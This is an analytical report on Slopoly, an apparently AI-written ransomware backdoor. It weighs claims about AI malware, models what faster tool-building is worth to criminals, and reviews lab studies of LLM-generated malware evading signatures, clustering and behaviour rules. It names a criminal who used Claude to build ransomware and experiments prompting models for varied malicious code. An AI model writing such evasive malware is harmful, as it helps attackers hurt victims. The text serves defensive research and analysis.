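Independent researchers seem to have said almost nothing about Slopoly by name. None appears to have published a challenge to IBM's reading of the code or a detailed confirmation of it, even though IBM had put a redacted copy on VirusTotal. Perhaps there was little to challenge, since IBM had already admitted that the script was poor and its authorship uncertain, which left the forecast as the main thing to dispute. The silence isn't evidence that other researchers agreed with IBM.

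### Whether Slopoly was a first

IBM named earlier examples of AI malware and did not call Slopoly the first of its kind. Katai's claim that it was the first depends on the words "production-grade" and "live attack", because the press had been reporting on malware probably written by a model for almost two years. BleepingComputer reported in April 2024 that a malicious PowerShell script looked AI-written, and in September 2024 that hackers had used AI-written malware in targeted attacks. The April script is a close parallel to Slopoly. Researchers at the security firm Proofpoint found it in a campaign against German organisations and suspected that a model had written it because of its careful comments.

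FunkSec is a stronger counterexample because it was a ransomware group. It appeared in late 2024 and named more than 80 victims that December. Check Point Research concluded in January 2025 that AI had probably helped the group write its tools, including the encryptor, and that its members seemed to have little technical skill. Check Point also found that FunkSec had recycled much of the data it published from older leaks, which casts doubt on its victim list. Even so, FunkSec was probably using AI-assisted code more than a year before IBM found Slopoly, and was using it for the encryptor, which matters more to an attack than a spare backdoor. The encryptor was written in Rust, one of the languages Pham thought still gave models trouble, though it was not an especially complex program.

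Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described another case in August 2025. A criminal had used Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have gotten core parts, such as the encryption, to work without Claude.

The evidence that a model helped write the malware is much better here than for Slopoly, because Anthropic could examine how the seller had used Claude, while IBM had to infer this from a finished script. IBM has better evidence that Slopoly was used, because it found the script on a victim's server. A forum sale doesn't show that any buyer managed to attack anyone.

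PromptLock, which ESET announced in late August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, was a research prototype from New York University. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype. The university's team had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it, and ESET found it there. Official bodies repeated ESET's news, including Thailand's national cyber emergency team, ThaiCERT, whose notice *PromptLock* (2025) has "First-Ever" in its headline. ThaiCERT's description matches the paper's design, including the use of SPECK, a lightweight cipher that the researchers chose because small models could easily write code for it.

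ESET was right that PromptLock used a model to produce its malicious code, but it mistakenly treated a sample on VirusTotal as a sign of criminal activity. IBM's claim doesn't have this weakness, because its investigators found Slopoly while responding to an actual attack. PromptLock was also a different kind of malware, AI-integrated, so it would not have counted as the same "first" even if criminals had made it. Criminals and state hackers were already using AI-integrated malware by the time Slopoly appeared. Geller (2025), in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, reported in November that Google had found at least five malware families that used AI.

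Slopoly is still slightly novel as an early public case of an established ransomware group, with capable developers of its own, using a backdoor that a model probably wrote. It may not be the earliest, since IBM noted that Unit 42 had reported similar uses of AI in ransomware attacks at about the same time.

### The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper

Researchers had reasons to distrust big claims about AI malware well before Slopoly. The security firm HYAS had promoted EyeSpy, a proof of concept that it said could plan and carry out attacks on its own. In Kosinski's article on IBM's website, *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*, Ruben Boonen of IBM's X-Force complained of "so much hype around AI" and thought people should not be too worried about AI malware at that point.

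A more damaging episode came in 2025 with the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, from a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security. It counted 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

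The figure includes every attack by any group that Siegel and colleagues labelled AI-enabled, whether or not the attack itself involved AI. The paper lists eight such groups, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74, and their totals add up to exactly 2,272. If one member of LockBit had used a chatbot to polish a phishing email, all 815 attacks would have counted.

The evidence for the paper's labels was also weak. For LockBit, the paper cites a general CISA overview of the group. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the period in question. The paper cites Check Point's analysis for FunkSec, but that group accounts for less than 3% of all the attacks.

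The paper also includes stranger examples, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of self-spreading malware from 2017 that it describes as AI-powered attacks. It presents EyeSpy as a recent example of malware, and only the title of a source in a footnote shows that EyeSpy was a proof of concept.

The claim spread anyway, and became stronger as it was repeated. MIT Sloan promoted the paper in a blog post headed "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the figure wasn't theoretical. By then, the paper's count of attacks by groups that supposedly used AI was being presented as a count of attacks that AI carried out.

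Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitored many ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous." He said it described almost every major group as using AI but gave no evidence, and that the claim wasn't true. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped the spread of WannaCry in 2017, said he laughed at the title and even harder at the methodology.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine reported that the school also gave the blog post a more neutral title. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* described the withdrawal as temporary.

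Michael Siegel, the lead author, promised a revised version. He said the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. These points are reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with a percentage given to two decimal places.

Critics also saw a conflict of interest. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, one as a co-founder. Techzine reported that the company was funding the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board. Safe Security sells cyber risk management, and the paper advised companies to adopt an AI-powered form of it.

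Beaumont's objection went beyond the statistics. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that incident response firms still trace break-ins to "the classics", such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. He added that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Taken literally, that was already too strong, because Anthropic had caught someone selling such ransomware. His point about break-ins holds up better, and the Slopoly case doesn't contradict it. That attack began when someone pasted a command from a fake web page, and the intruders brought in the script, which a model had probably written, only after they had access.

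## What faster malware development is worth to a ransomware group

IBM argues that because AI has made software much cheaper to write, malware is getting cheaper too. It calls this "a numbers game" and expects AI to multiply what attackers can do before it makes their malware more sophisticated. The malware doesn't have to be good, because attackers "use whatever works", and a plain backdoor often works. IBM considers underestimating this effect one of the biggest mistakes a defender can make.

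Faster malware development leads to many more attacks only if building tools took up much of a ransomware group's time, or if the new tools work better than the old ones.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose an attack takes one unit of work, and building tools takes a share f of it. If a model makes tool-building s times faster, that share shrinks to f/s, while the rest of the work, 1 − f, takes as long as before. With the same labour, the group can then carry out more attacks by a factor of

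1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole machine.

If building tools is a tenth of the work in an attack and an AI model makes it ten times faster, each attack takes 91% as much work as before, and the group's output rises by about 10%. Even instant tool-building would raise output by only 11%, because the other nine tenths of the work remains. If building tools is half the work, the same tenfold speedup raises output by about 82%.

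AI could also help by making tools harder to detect. Suppose unfamiliar code raises the share of attempts that succeed from 20% to 25%. A hundred attempts then produce 25 successful attacks instead of 20, a quarter more, even if the group saves no time. For this to happen, only one in sixteen of the attempts that used to fail has to succeed.

| What AI changes | Successful attacks, compared with before |
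|---|---|
| 10% of the work becomes ten times faster | 1.10 |
| 50% of the work becomes ten times faster | 1.82 |
| Success rises from 20% to 25% | 1.25 |
| 10% of the work becomes ten times faster, and success rises to 25% | 1.37 |
| 60% of the work becomes twice as fast | 1.43 |

On these numbers, better evasion matters more than faster tool-building unless tools take up more than about 22% of the work. A failed attempt wastes everything the group put into it, including the access and the intruders' time, so a higher success rate reduces all of that waste. But the comparison assumes that attempts often fail because tools are detected. If most fail for another reason, such as a stolen password that no longer works, new code will help few of them succeed.

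The formula also overstates the value of faster tool-building, because it assumes that whoever saves time can spend it on more intrusions. In a group with separate developers, a faster developer may just finish early, while the people who carry out intrusions stay as busy as before.

Groups also reuse their tools. Suppose a group spends 200 hours writing a backdoor and uses it in 80 attacks, each needing another 100 hours of work. The backdoor then adds only 2.5 hours per attack, so writing it ten times faster would allow about 2% more attacks in the same total time.

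Reuse complicates IBM's prediction of single-use, or ephemeral, malware. At ten times the old speed, writing a new backdoor for every attack would take 20 hours per attack, compared with 2.5 hours for the reused one. The group would make about 15% fewer attempts. If its success rate rose to 25%, it would still gain, but only by about 7%. If rewriting became a hundred times faster, a new backdoor would take only 2 hours per attack, and the group would keep the full one-quarter gain from the higher success rate. Single-use malware is therefore most worthwhile when rewriting takes almost no time. That may already be true of a short script like Slopoly, though someone still has to test each version.

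### How groups divide the work

No one has published a measurement of f for a ransomware group. The closest evidence comes from Conti's internal chats, which a Ukrainian researcher leaked in 2022. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 168,000 of the messages and traced payments through the Bitcoin addresses in them.

In one chat, a Conti manager who oversaw development and infrastructure listed a monthly payroll of $146,294 for about 80 people. The list did not cover the whole organisation, and Gray and colleagues found at least $21.9 million in salary payments overall. Still, replacing everyone on the list with AI would have saved Conti only about $1.8 million a year, or about 1% of the $180 million in ransom that the analysis firm Chainalysis traced to the group in 2021.

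Development looks more important when measured by headcount. The leaked server had 463 user names, so the team may have made up around a sixth of the operation. This estimate is crude because some people use several names and not everyone on the team wrote malware.

Conti's recruitment suggests that it was short of both programmers and people to carry out attacks. In late 2021 it advertised on RAMP, a criminal forum, for intruders who could get past security software, people who already controlled infected company computers, and senders of targeted email. None of these jobs involved writing malware, but the group's apparent recruiters had also been looking for C++ programmers and web developers on other forums.

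The way criminals share ransoms suggests that good intruders are scarcer than good software. Among the Conti payment addresses where Gray and colleagues could see a split, the group most often kept 20% and left the rest to the affiliate. Sellers of other malware offer similar terms. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* describes a password-stealing crew that gave affiliates 85% of the revenue and disguised their malware for them by hand. If software were the main constraint, its developers could probably demand a larger share.

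According to ChannelE2E, Black Basta, another ransomware group whose chats leaked, had specialists, separate from its developers, who disguised its malware and C2 traffic. Its independent affiliates worked in their own teams with their own tools, so they would not necessarily have saved time if the core developers did.

### What malware, evasion and access cost

Market prices show roughly how much money a model could save a criminal who would otherwise buy tools. Cyberoo lists 2025 prices for five infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords and similar data. Paganini's *OnyxC2 Malware-as-a-Service Offers Enterprise-Grade Data Theft* (2026) describes a newer one. Recorded Future's *Malware Crypting Services and the Threat Actors Who Sell Them* surveys 24 sellers of crypting, wrapping malware so that security software doesn't recognise it. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted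 to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) covers the market for access to companies' networks on five forums in the second half of 2025.

| For sale | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Infostealer rental | $120–350 a month | Cyberoo |
| OnyxC2 rental | $250 or $500 a month | Paganini |
| OnyxC2 source code | $6,000 | Paganini |
| Crypting one file | From about $30 | Recorded Future |
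| Private crypting from one established seller | $6,000 a month | Recorded Future |
| Access to a company's network, on RAMP | Almost $6,400 on average | Rapid7 |

Malware is cheap to rent. OnyxC2 comes with a keylogger and a traffic relay, neither of which IBM describes in Slopoly, and its sellers promise a refund if security software detects a build. The security firm BlackFog found that one malicious component was still undetected on VirusTotal at the end of May 2026. Having a model write a simple backdoor may therefore save a criminal only a few hundred dollars a month compared with renting something better.

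Evading detection can cost far more. The private crypting service in the table costs as much each month as OnyxC2's complete source code. For that price, the seller promises to replace the disguise within 24 hours if security software detects it. For $20,000, the price of its most expensive package, the same seller promises a replacement within four hours. Another seller charges $500 a week and claims to re-encrypt customers' files every ten minutes.

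These prices support the idea that criminals value evasion more than saving time on coding. They also show that sellers could offer fresh-looking malware without using a language model, so a group that already pays for it may gain little more from AI. The sellers' claims deserve some caution. One advertised a test in which its product evaded most security software, but named CrowdStrike as the main exception. Crypting mainly changes how a program looks, so Recorded Future advises defenders to watch for the behaviour a disguised program still needs to run.

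Access prices are harder to interpret. The average asking price across all five forums was $113,275, against $2,726 a year earlier, but most of that increase may come from a change in the survey. Rapid7 had added two forums, and one of them, DarkForums, had much higher prices than the rest. RAMP is a better guide because ransomware affiliates use it, although two sellers posted nearly 79% of the offers there. In Rapid7's earlier data, nearly 40% of offers cost between $500 and $1,000.

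Suppose an affiliate pays $2,700 for each access, roughly the earlier average. Its access spending per successful attack is $13,500 at a 20% success rate and falls to $10,800 at 25%. The $2,700 saved would pay for several months of malware rental, and the affiliate would also waste less time on failed intrusions.

Many intruders don't need new malware to get in. Rapid7 (2026) reports that valid accounts without multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password) accounted for 43.9% of incidents in 2025.

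The cost of using AI varies widely. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that stolen ChatGPT accounts start at 10 cents. Running a model on private hardware avoids bans and monitoring, but forum users quoted in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". IBM expects most criminals to rely on free, anonymous access or on models they host themselves. If so, many will use weaker models than the best available and save less time.

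### How quickly VoidLink's developer worked

VoidLink, the cloud malware framework that one person probably built with an AI assistant, provides the best public evidence on how much AI can speed up malware development. The earliest plan that Check Point Research recovered, dated 27 November 2025, sets out 20 weeks of work for three teams, each using a different programming language. The project's files later listed it as a 30-week effort. By 4 December, a week after the first plan, the developer had a working program of more than 88,000 lines.

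At face value, that is 20 to 30 times faster than planned, and the saving in labour would be even larger because the plan assumed three teams. But this compares a week of actual work with a hypothetical project. According to CTech's account of the research, the AI model planned the work for a human team and then did most of it itself.

The developer also had material to work from. The instructions mention a file describing the C2 architecture, and Check Point thinks the developer supplied a small existing codebase, which the model then rewrote. Line count is a poor measure of progress because a longer program isn't necessarily better.

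Check Point also tried the method by giving the recovered specifications to the same AI coding tool, which began to produce code resembling VoidLink's in structure and content. This makes it more believable that a model wrote most of VoidLink's code. But the experiment doesn't show how long the whole job would take someone else. The researchers started with finished design documents, and a developer using this method still has to test the program, fit its parts together and refine the plans.

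For a group that spends a tenth of its effort on tools, the exact speedup hardly matters. Raising s from 10 to 30 increases its output from 1.10 to 1.11 times the original level. Even if the AI-written schedule was three times too long, the group would still get most of the available gain. It would be more useful to know how much of the group's work a model can speed up.

VoidLink's author also isn't typical of ransomware crews. According to Check Point Research, this developer had deep security knowledge and worked methodically, starting with written goals and coding standards and then building in short stages that each ended in working code. Most people on criminal forums instead ask a model for malware as if they were typing into a search engine. Slopoly looks more like the product of that approach because it contains an unused function and a false claim that it is polymorphic, though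 one script isn't enough to establish how its author worked.

There may be more developers like VoidLink's than the forums suggest, because skilled criminals discuss their methods less openly.

### Who gains most

The example so far has held the number of criminals fixed, but cheaper tools could also attract new ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Attempts per attacker were never the largest source of change in any of its nine scenarios. The estimators' reasons included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers and successful attacks mainly against smaller companies.

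This evidence is suggestive at best, because most of the estimates came from a language model role-playing different security experts. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, and expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The numbers also reflect AI as of October 2025 and leave out most of what defenders might do in response.

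Cynthia Kaiser, who leads ransomware research at the security firm Halcyon, expects a surge of low-skilled attackers. Muncaster reports that her team counted 38 underground posts about AI crime tools in December and 1,486 in February. But posts measure interest and advertising, and many of the tools disappoint. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that some were little more than public models resold at inflated prices.

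*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of criminal communities, found that up to the end of 2025, low-skilled criminals got little from *vibe coding* compared with using ready-made scripts. Vibe coding means describing a program to a model and letting it write the code. It became widespread underground in 2026, but only people who were already skilled used it effectively. This fits the market prices, since a novice could already rent decent malware for a few hundred dollars. Novices usually lack the knowledge to take over a company's network after getting in, and a backdoor doesn't supply that.

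Moderately skilled affiliates probably have more to gain. They know how to run an intrusion and get their encryptor from the ransomware's developers, but they may not have a programmer to adapt a loader or rewrite a script that security software has started to catch. A model could do some of this work and perhaps replace an expensive crypting service. Affiliates also keep most of each ransom, so they would get most of the benefit if more attacks succeeded. This is an inference from prices and the division of labour, because no study has measured it.

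Ransomware groups may save the most time on work other than malware development. Rapid7 describes criminals using AI to profile targets, write phishing messages, translate their communications with victims and sort through stolen data. In the worked example, doing 60% of the work twice as fast allows 43% more attacks. Building tools ten times faster adds far fewer, because it is only a tenth of the work. ReliaQuest, a security firm that reviewed incidents involving AI, found it used for phishing pages and web shells (small programs that give an intruder control of a web server). According to Muncaster (2026), in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, the firm concluded that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster without fundamentally changing how intruders work.

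This broader use of AI supports IBM's claim about reducing the time needed to "develop and execute an attack", which involves much more than writing backdoors. Slopoly itself is evidence only for the development part of that claim.

Groups with their own developers, such as Hive0163, are best placed to use AI well because they can test and correct what a model writes. Hive0163 also has a lot of code to maintain. IBM has seen versions of the group's backdoor framework in PowerShell, PHP, C/C++, Java and JavaScript, for both Windows and Linux. Coding models are well suited to translating programs between languages, and in a fairly closed group the people who save time may be able to spend it on intrusions.

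But Hive0163 also had less to gain from any one new tool. It already had private crypters and several working backdoors, so an AI-written script would raise the group's success rate only if it evaded detection better than those did. And in early 2026, while it was exploiting the undisclosed Cisco flaw, the group may have had access to more networks than its members could work through. If so, it might have gained more from help with running the intrusions than from another backdoor, which would not have let its members handle more networks.

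## Laboratory tests of AI-written malware and what they mean for defenders

A new backdoor helps a ransomware group most when it gets past defences that would have caught the old one. IBM expects AI to make this more common. It predicts that file signatures will lose value, so it recommends behaviour-based detection. It also expects attribution to become harder, because different groups will use throwaway C2 programs that resemble one another. Finally, it expects analysts to find it harder to tell whether a model wrote a piece of malware, especially if the malware has been compiled from readable code into machine instructions.

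IBM gives no measurements for these forecasts. Researchers have tested parts of all three in the laboratory, though mostly with models that are older or much smaller than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

### What changes when a model rewrites a script

The simplest signature is a hash, a string of characters calculated from the entire contents of a file. Changing one letter in a comment produces a different hash. If a security product blocks Slopoly by its hash, a criminal can evade the block by having a model rename a variable, or just by adding a blank line.

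Slopoly probably didn't need even that, because its builder seems to have put a timestamp and a session number into each script. Two copies made a minute apart would therefore have had different hashes. The one Slopoly hash in IBM's report is for the redacted copy that IBM uploaded to VirusTotal, so it would not match the script on the victim's server either.

Other signatures tolerate some changes. *FDM* (2026), a guide to building malware detectors, explains that YARA, a common tool for writing signatures, uses rules that list several pieces of text and specify which must appear. A YARA rule that requires both "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client" and the name of Slopoly's log file would catch any copy that contains them, whatever its session number. But a model that rewrote the script from scratch would probably choose different words.

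Even if a model rewrites the whole script with new names, a new structure and no comments, the new version still has to do the same job.

| What a defender can look for | After the rewrite | What else the criminal would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The file's hash | Different | Nothing |
| Distinctive phrases in the code | Probably different | Nothing |
| A scheduled task that starts a PowerShell script | Still there, perhaps under a new name | How the backdoor survives a restart |
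| Messages to one server every 30 and 50 seconds | Still there | The timing of the messages |
| PowerShell starting the Windows command prompt | Still there | How the backdoor runs commands |

A criminal can ask a model to change these things too. Slopoly's Jitter function would presumably have made the timing less regular if the script had called it. But a program has a limited number of ways to survive a restart or run a command, and Windows can record most of them. Telling malware from legitimate software is harder, because legitimate software does the same things. Administrators run PowerShell scripts from scheduled tasks, and ordinary programs check for updates at regular intervals, so a useful rule has to combine several signs.

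Signatures also take time to produce. *Trident* (2026), a study of automated malware detection, describes the usual method, in which analysts examine samples of known malware, find a short sequence of bytes unique to each, and block every file that contains it. The security firm must then send the new signature to its customers' machines. A signature taken from an attack on one victim can protect later victims, but it doesn't help if a group uses the tool only once.

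### How much generated malware varies

*The Infinite Mutation Engine* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's malicious code varies across repeated requests for the same program. It cites Slopoly as evidence that models can produce variants that evade signatures. That goes beyond what IBM reported, since IBM had one script and did not test it against signatures.

The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, to write data-stealing programs in Lua, a small scripting language. Each program had one part to find files, one to encrypt them, one to send them to a server, and a main script to run these three parts. One instance of the model wrote the code and another wrote tests for the first three parts, while an ordinary Python program checked the finished program. Code that failed went back for repair, so the results cover only programs that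 worked.

The researchers produced 200 programs in this way. For half, they gave the model only a description of what the code should do. For the other half, they also gave it a record of earlier versions and told it to do something different. To compare two versions, they counted the changes needed to turn the structure of one into that of the other and scaled the result from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different).

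| Part of the program | Average difference, variety not requested | Average difference, variety requested |
|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Encryption | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sending data | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Main script | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The model varied the first three parts a good deal without being asked. Only the main script came out almost the same each time, and asking for variety made a large difference there. The averages understate the change in the encryption code. The model used the same general type of cipher in 89 of the 100 versions when it wasn't asked for variety, but gave every version its own design when it was.

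Security firms group similar malware samples into families so that one analysis covers many files, and this much variety can disrupt that grouping. When the model had instructions to vary its code, a standard grouping method could not place 88 to 93% of the versions in any family for three of the four parts. The instruction explains only some of this, since the method already failed on 91% of the file-finding code without it. The instruction had the opposite effect on the data-sending code, where the share that the method could not place fell from 81% to 2% because nearly all the versions used one of two designs.

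Signatures did much better than grouping. One to three short signatures caught all 100 versions of each part, and one was enough for the data-sending code and the main script. The parts had to fit together, so every version kept the same file names and function names where one part called another. Hortea and colleagues conclude that traditional signatures remain effective against modular malware written by a model.

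That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the shared names came from the experiment's design. The researchers acknowledge that a criminal who asked for one self-contained program would not need those names. They also had all 100 versions when they chose their signatures, while a defender often starts with one. To limit false alarms, they excluded sequences made up only of Lua keywords and standard names, which is a weaker check than testing the signatures on a large collection of harmless software.

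Slopoly is a single script, so it has no internal connections of this kind. But it must send messages in a format its server can process. IBM published that format, including the labels "heartbeat" and "wait_command". A group that rewrites only the backdoor must keep the format, so defenders who can read the traffic can look for it. To make the backdoor fully disposable, the group would have to keep changing the server software too.

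Assuming a discount for reused prompts, each working program cost an average of $0.41, or $0.73 when the researchers asked for variety. Recorded Future found that crypting one file costs about $30, although the researchers' figures leave out the labour of building their system. Still, the cost of the model is unlikely to stop a criminal from using a new script for every victim.

Very small models could not do this. The researchers asked seven models that could run on an ordinary computer to write only the file-finding code. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), produced 126 working versions in 2,480 attempts, and the five smallest produced none. This limit could matter for criminals who host their own models, but many such models are much larger.

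Two other experiments tested generated malware against detection tools. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used language models to rewrite parts of ten Windows malware samples, producing 618 variants. Antivirus detection rates typically fell by only 10 to 15%. But up to 91% of attempts to evade one machine-learning detector succeeded, so newer methods of inspecting files aren't necessarily harder to fool.

Edward and Eslamimehr (2026) reported a far larger effect in *CogniCrypt*. They had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 write 2,500 malicious programs, then compiled them. ClamAV, a free antivirus scanner, was 95% accurate on conventional malware but only 45% accurate on the new programs. The accuracy of a set of YARA rules fell from 96% to 60%.

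These results are weak evidence because the numbers don't fit the description of the test. According to the paper, all 2,500 files were malicious, which would make every file that ClamAV flagged a correct detection. Its precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) should therefore have been 100%, but the paper gives it as 50%.

The comparison would be unfair even if the numbers were consistent. A signature scanner checks for known malware, and programs written for an experiment are new to it whether a person or an AI wrote them. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would have needed to test equally new malware written by people.

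Gen Digital's *Promptmorphism* (2026) describes rapid rewriting outside the laboratory. The security firm tracked a loader (a small program that fetches or unpacks other malware) used by several criminal campaigns. Within days, its developers stored the hidden malware as encrypted data, then as text, then as ten separate pieces of text, and later inside the program's own instructions. They also changed the cipher at least once, but the loader did the same job throughout.

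Gen Digital does not establish that a model wrote any of these versions. It says that templates, automated build systems or manual rewriting can produce the same pattern, and that criminals have long sent each victim a slightly different file. It also points out that frequent rewriting creates problems for the criminals, because new versions bring new bugs and may not work reliably on every machine. A loader suits frequent rewriting because it is small and is usually the first part of an attack that security software examines. A few extra hours undetected can be enough for the rest of the attack to proceed.

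### Whether generated malware still behaves like malware

Behaviour-based detection should keep working if a rewritten program does the same things as the original. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, published in June 2026, tested this in PowerShell, the language Slopoly uses. Its dataset contains 1,944 malicious samples, each paired with a description of what it does. Of these, 817 are complete scripts, none much longer than 250 lines, and 1,127 are single-line commands. The researchers removed obfuscation from the scripts so that the models would learn to write malware but not to disguise it.

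The researchers used four open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In early trials, the unmodified models were not accurate enough to produce working PowerShell malware, so the researchers trained them further on most of the dataset. They then gave each model 236 descriptions left out of that training and compared its code with the real malware in three stages.

The first stage compared the text of the code, and the second compared its quality. The best model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced valid PowerShell 93% of the time. A Microsoft tool that checks for good programming practice reported no problems in 44% of that model's scripts, compared with 39% of the real malware. This fits the idea that models write tidier malware than people do, but a gap of five percentage points is little help in judging any one script.

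In the third stage, the researchers ran each generated script and its real counterpart in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that records what a program does. They then checked which behaviour-based detection rules from Sigma, a public collection, each script set off. To score a pair, they divided the number of rules that both scripts set off by the number that at least one set off. If the real script set off four rules and the generated one set off three of those and no others, the score would be 75%.

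For the DeepSeek model, the median score was 84.5%, and in 48.4% of cases the two scripts set off exactly the same rules. The other models matched exactly in 31 to 47% of cases. Compressing the DeepSeek model to run on a cheaper machine reduced its exact matches to 36%. Even when the generated scripts behaved as intended, their text often differed from that of the originals.

This suggests that a rule that catches existing PowerShell malware will often also catch a version written by an AI model, though there are several reasons for caution.

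The behaviour test included only the 212 cases in which the real malware triggered at least one rule. The other 24, about a tenth of the total, triggered none, either because the rules missed what the code did or because it did little in the sandbox. Judging by how the researchers chose their test cases, nearly half were single-line commands, which are much easier to reproduce than a backdoor. The descriptions also spelled out each operation step by step, which left the models fewer decisions than a vague request would.

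Most importantly, the researchers did not ask the models to avoid detection, and they had switched off the sandbox's security software. The study shows that generated malware can behave like ordinary malware. A criminal who knows the public rules could ask for code that does the same job by less familiar means, but the experiment did not test this. Hortea and colleagues also did not test behaviour-based detection.

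### From the sandbox to a live network

Behaviour-based detection has weaknesses unrelated to AI. In *What Malware Actually Does*, Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) ran 8,047 files, 6,835 of them malicious, in a sandbox. Only 2,516 files, including about a quarter of the malicious ones, showed enough behaviour to analyse. All 200 samples of one family, Phorpiex, checked their environment and shut down within seconds.

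Malware that hides from a sandbox still has to act on a victim's machine, so sandbox evasion is mainly a limit on testing. False alarms are a bigger problem for live networks. In the final test, the detector correctly classified 94.4% of the files that did act, missing only 5 of 269 malicious files but wrongly flagging 16 of 109 harmless ones.

More than two thirds of the files in that test were malicious, while on a company's computers almost none are. If one in every thousand programs were malicious and the detector checked 100,000 of them at the same error rates, it would catch about 98 of the 100 malicious programs and raise around 14,700 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Commercial products have to raise far fewer false alarms than this, which means they will miss some attacks. The harmless files also came from different sources than the malware, so the detector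 may have learned some differences unrelated to malice.

An experiment on isolated programs also leaves out what attackers and defenders do. Intruders who lose one backdoor can switch to another, and Hive0163 was well equipped to do so. Defenders may receive a correct alert and not read it until the next morning. Slopoly stayed on the compromised server for more than a week, but IBM doesn't say what security software the victim used or whether it raised an alarm, so the case doesn't show how well either kind of detection works. Records from customers' machines are better evidence, and Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) concluded from them that existing detection works.

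### Who made it

Analysts often connect attacks through shared code, such as the self-deleting file in both Supper and the Interlock encryptor. If Hive0163 had a model write each tool from scratch, clues like this could disappear.

Code that is easy to generate could also lead analysts to link unrelated attacks. IBM expects "disparate, largely similar" C2 programs to become harder to trace to one developer. The experiment by Hortea and colleagues offers some support. When the instructions didn't ask for variety, all 100 versions of the data-sending code used the same network protocol, data encoding and ten-second time limit. An analyst who found these choices in two attacks might take them for one programmer's habits. But every version came from the same instructions. Two criminals would probably word their requests differently, and no one seems to have measured how similar the resulting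 code would be.

A model can also disguise a human programmer's style. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could change a program's style enough to fool software trained to recognise its author. They reported difficulty keeping the rewritten programs working. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

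Investigators can also use other evidence to attribute attacks. IBM linked Slopoly to Hive0163 through the malware that installed it, and Amazon recognised Interlock by its ransom note and negotiation site. A ransomware group can't easily keep replacing its note and site, because victims have to know whom to pay and believe that the group will keep its word.

Server addresses are useful too, though they don't last. IBM's list of technical clues for finding Hive0163 contains one file hash and 38 domains and internet addresses. Thirty-three of those are temporary addresses that relay traffic through Cloudflare, and Slopoly's own domain was already inactive when IBM published the list. The group may keep using such relays after any single address stops working.

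Gen Digital recommends identifying the whole campaign, including its servers, timing, targets and lures. *Tracking What Works* (2026) applies a version of this idea to password-stealing malware, using the tricks that persuaded victims to install it as signatures for finding related attacks. Attackers' habits can also mislead defenders. Many groups use ClickFix, AzCopy and Remote Desktop, so none of these identifies Hive0163 by itself, and affiliates who move between ransomware brands take their habits with them.

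In ransomware attacks, being unable to link malware to a group may matter most in the hours before encryption. A defender who recognises NodeSnake knows that Interlock may follow and can disconnect machines immediately. A defender who finds an unfamiliar backdoor doesn't have that warning. The ransom note will eventually identify the group, but this is much less useful after encryption.

IBM also notes that the industry uses malware to estimate a group's capabilities. This inference is already unreliable, because the estimate can be too high or too low. VoidLink looked like a team's work but probably wasn't, and a group able to exploit an undisclosed Cisco flaw also used the crude Slopoly.

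### Whether a model wrote it

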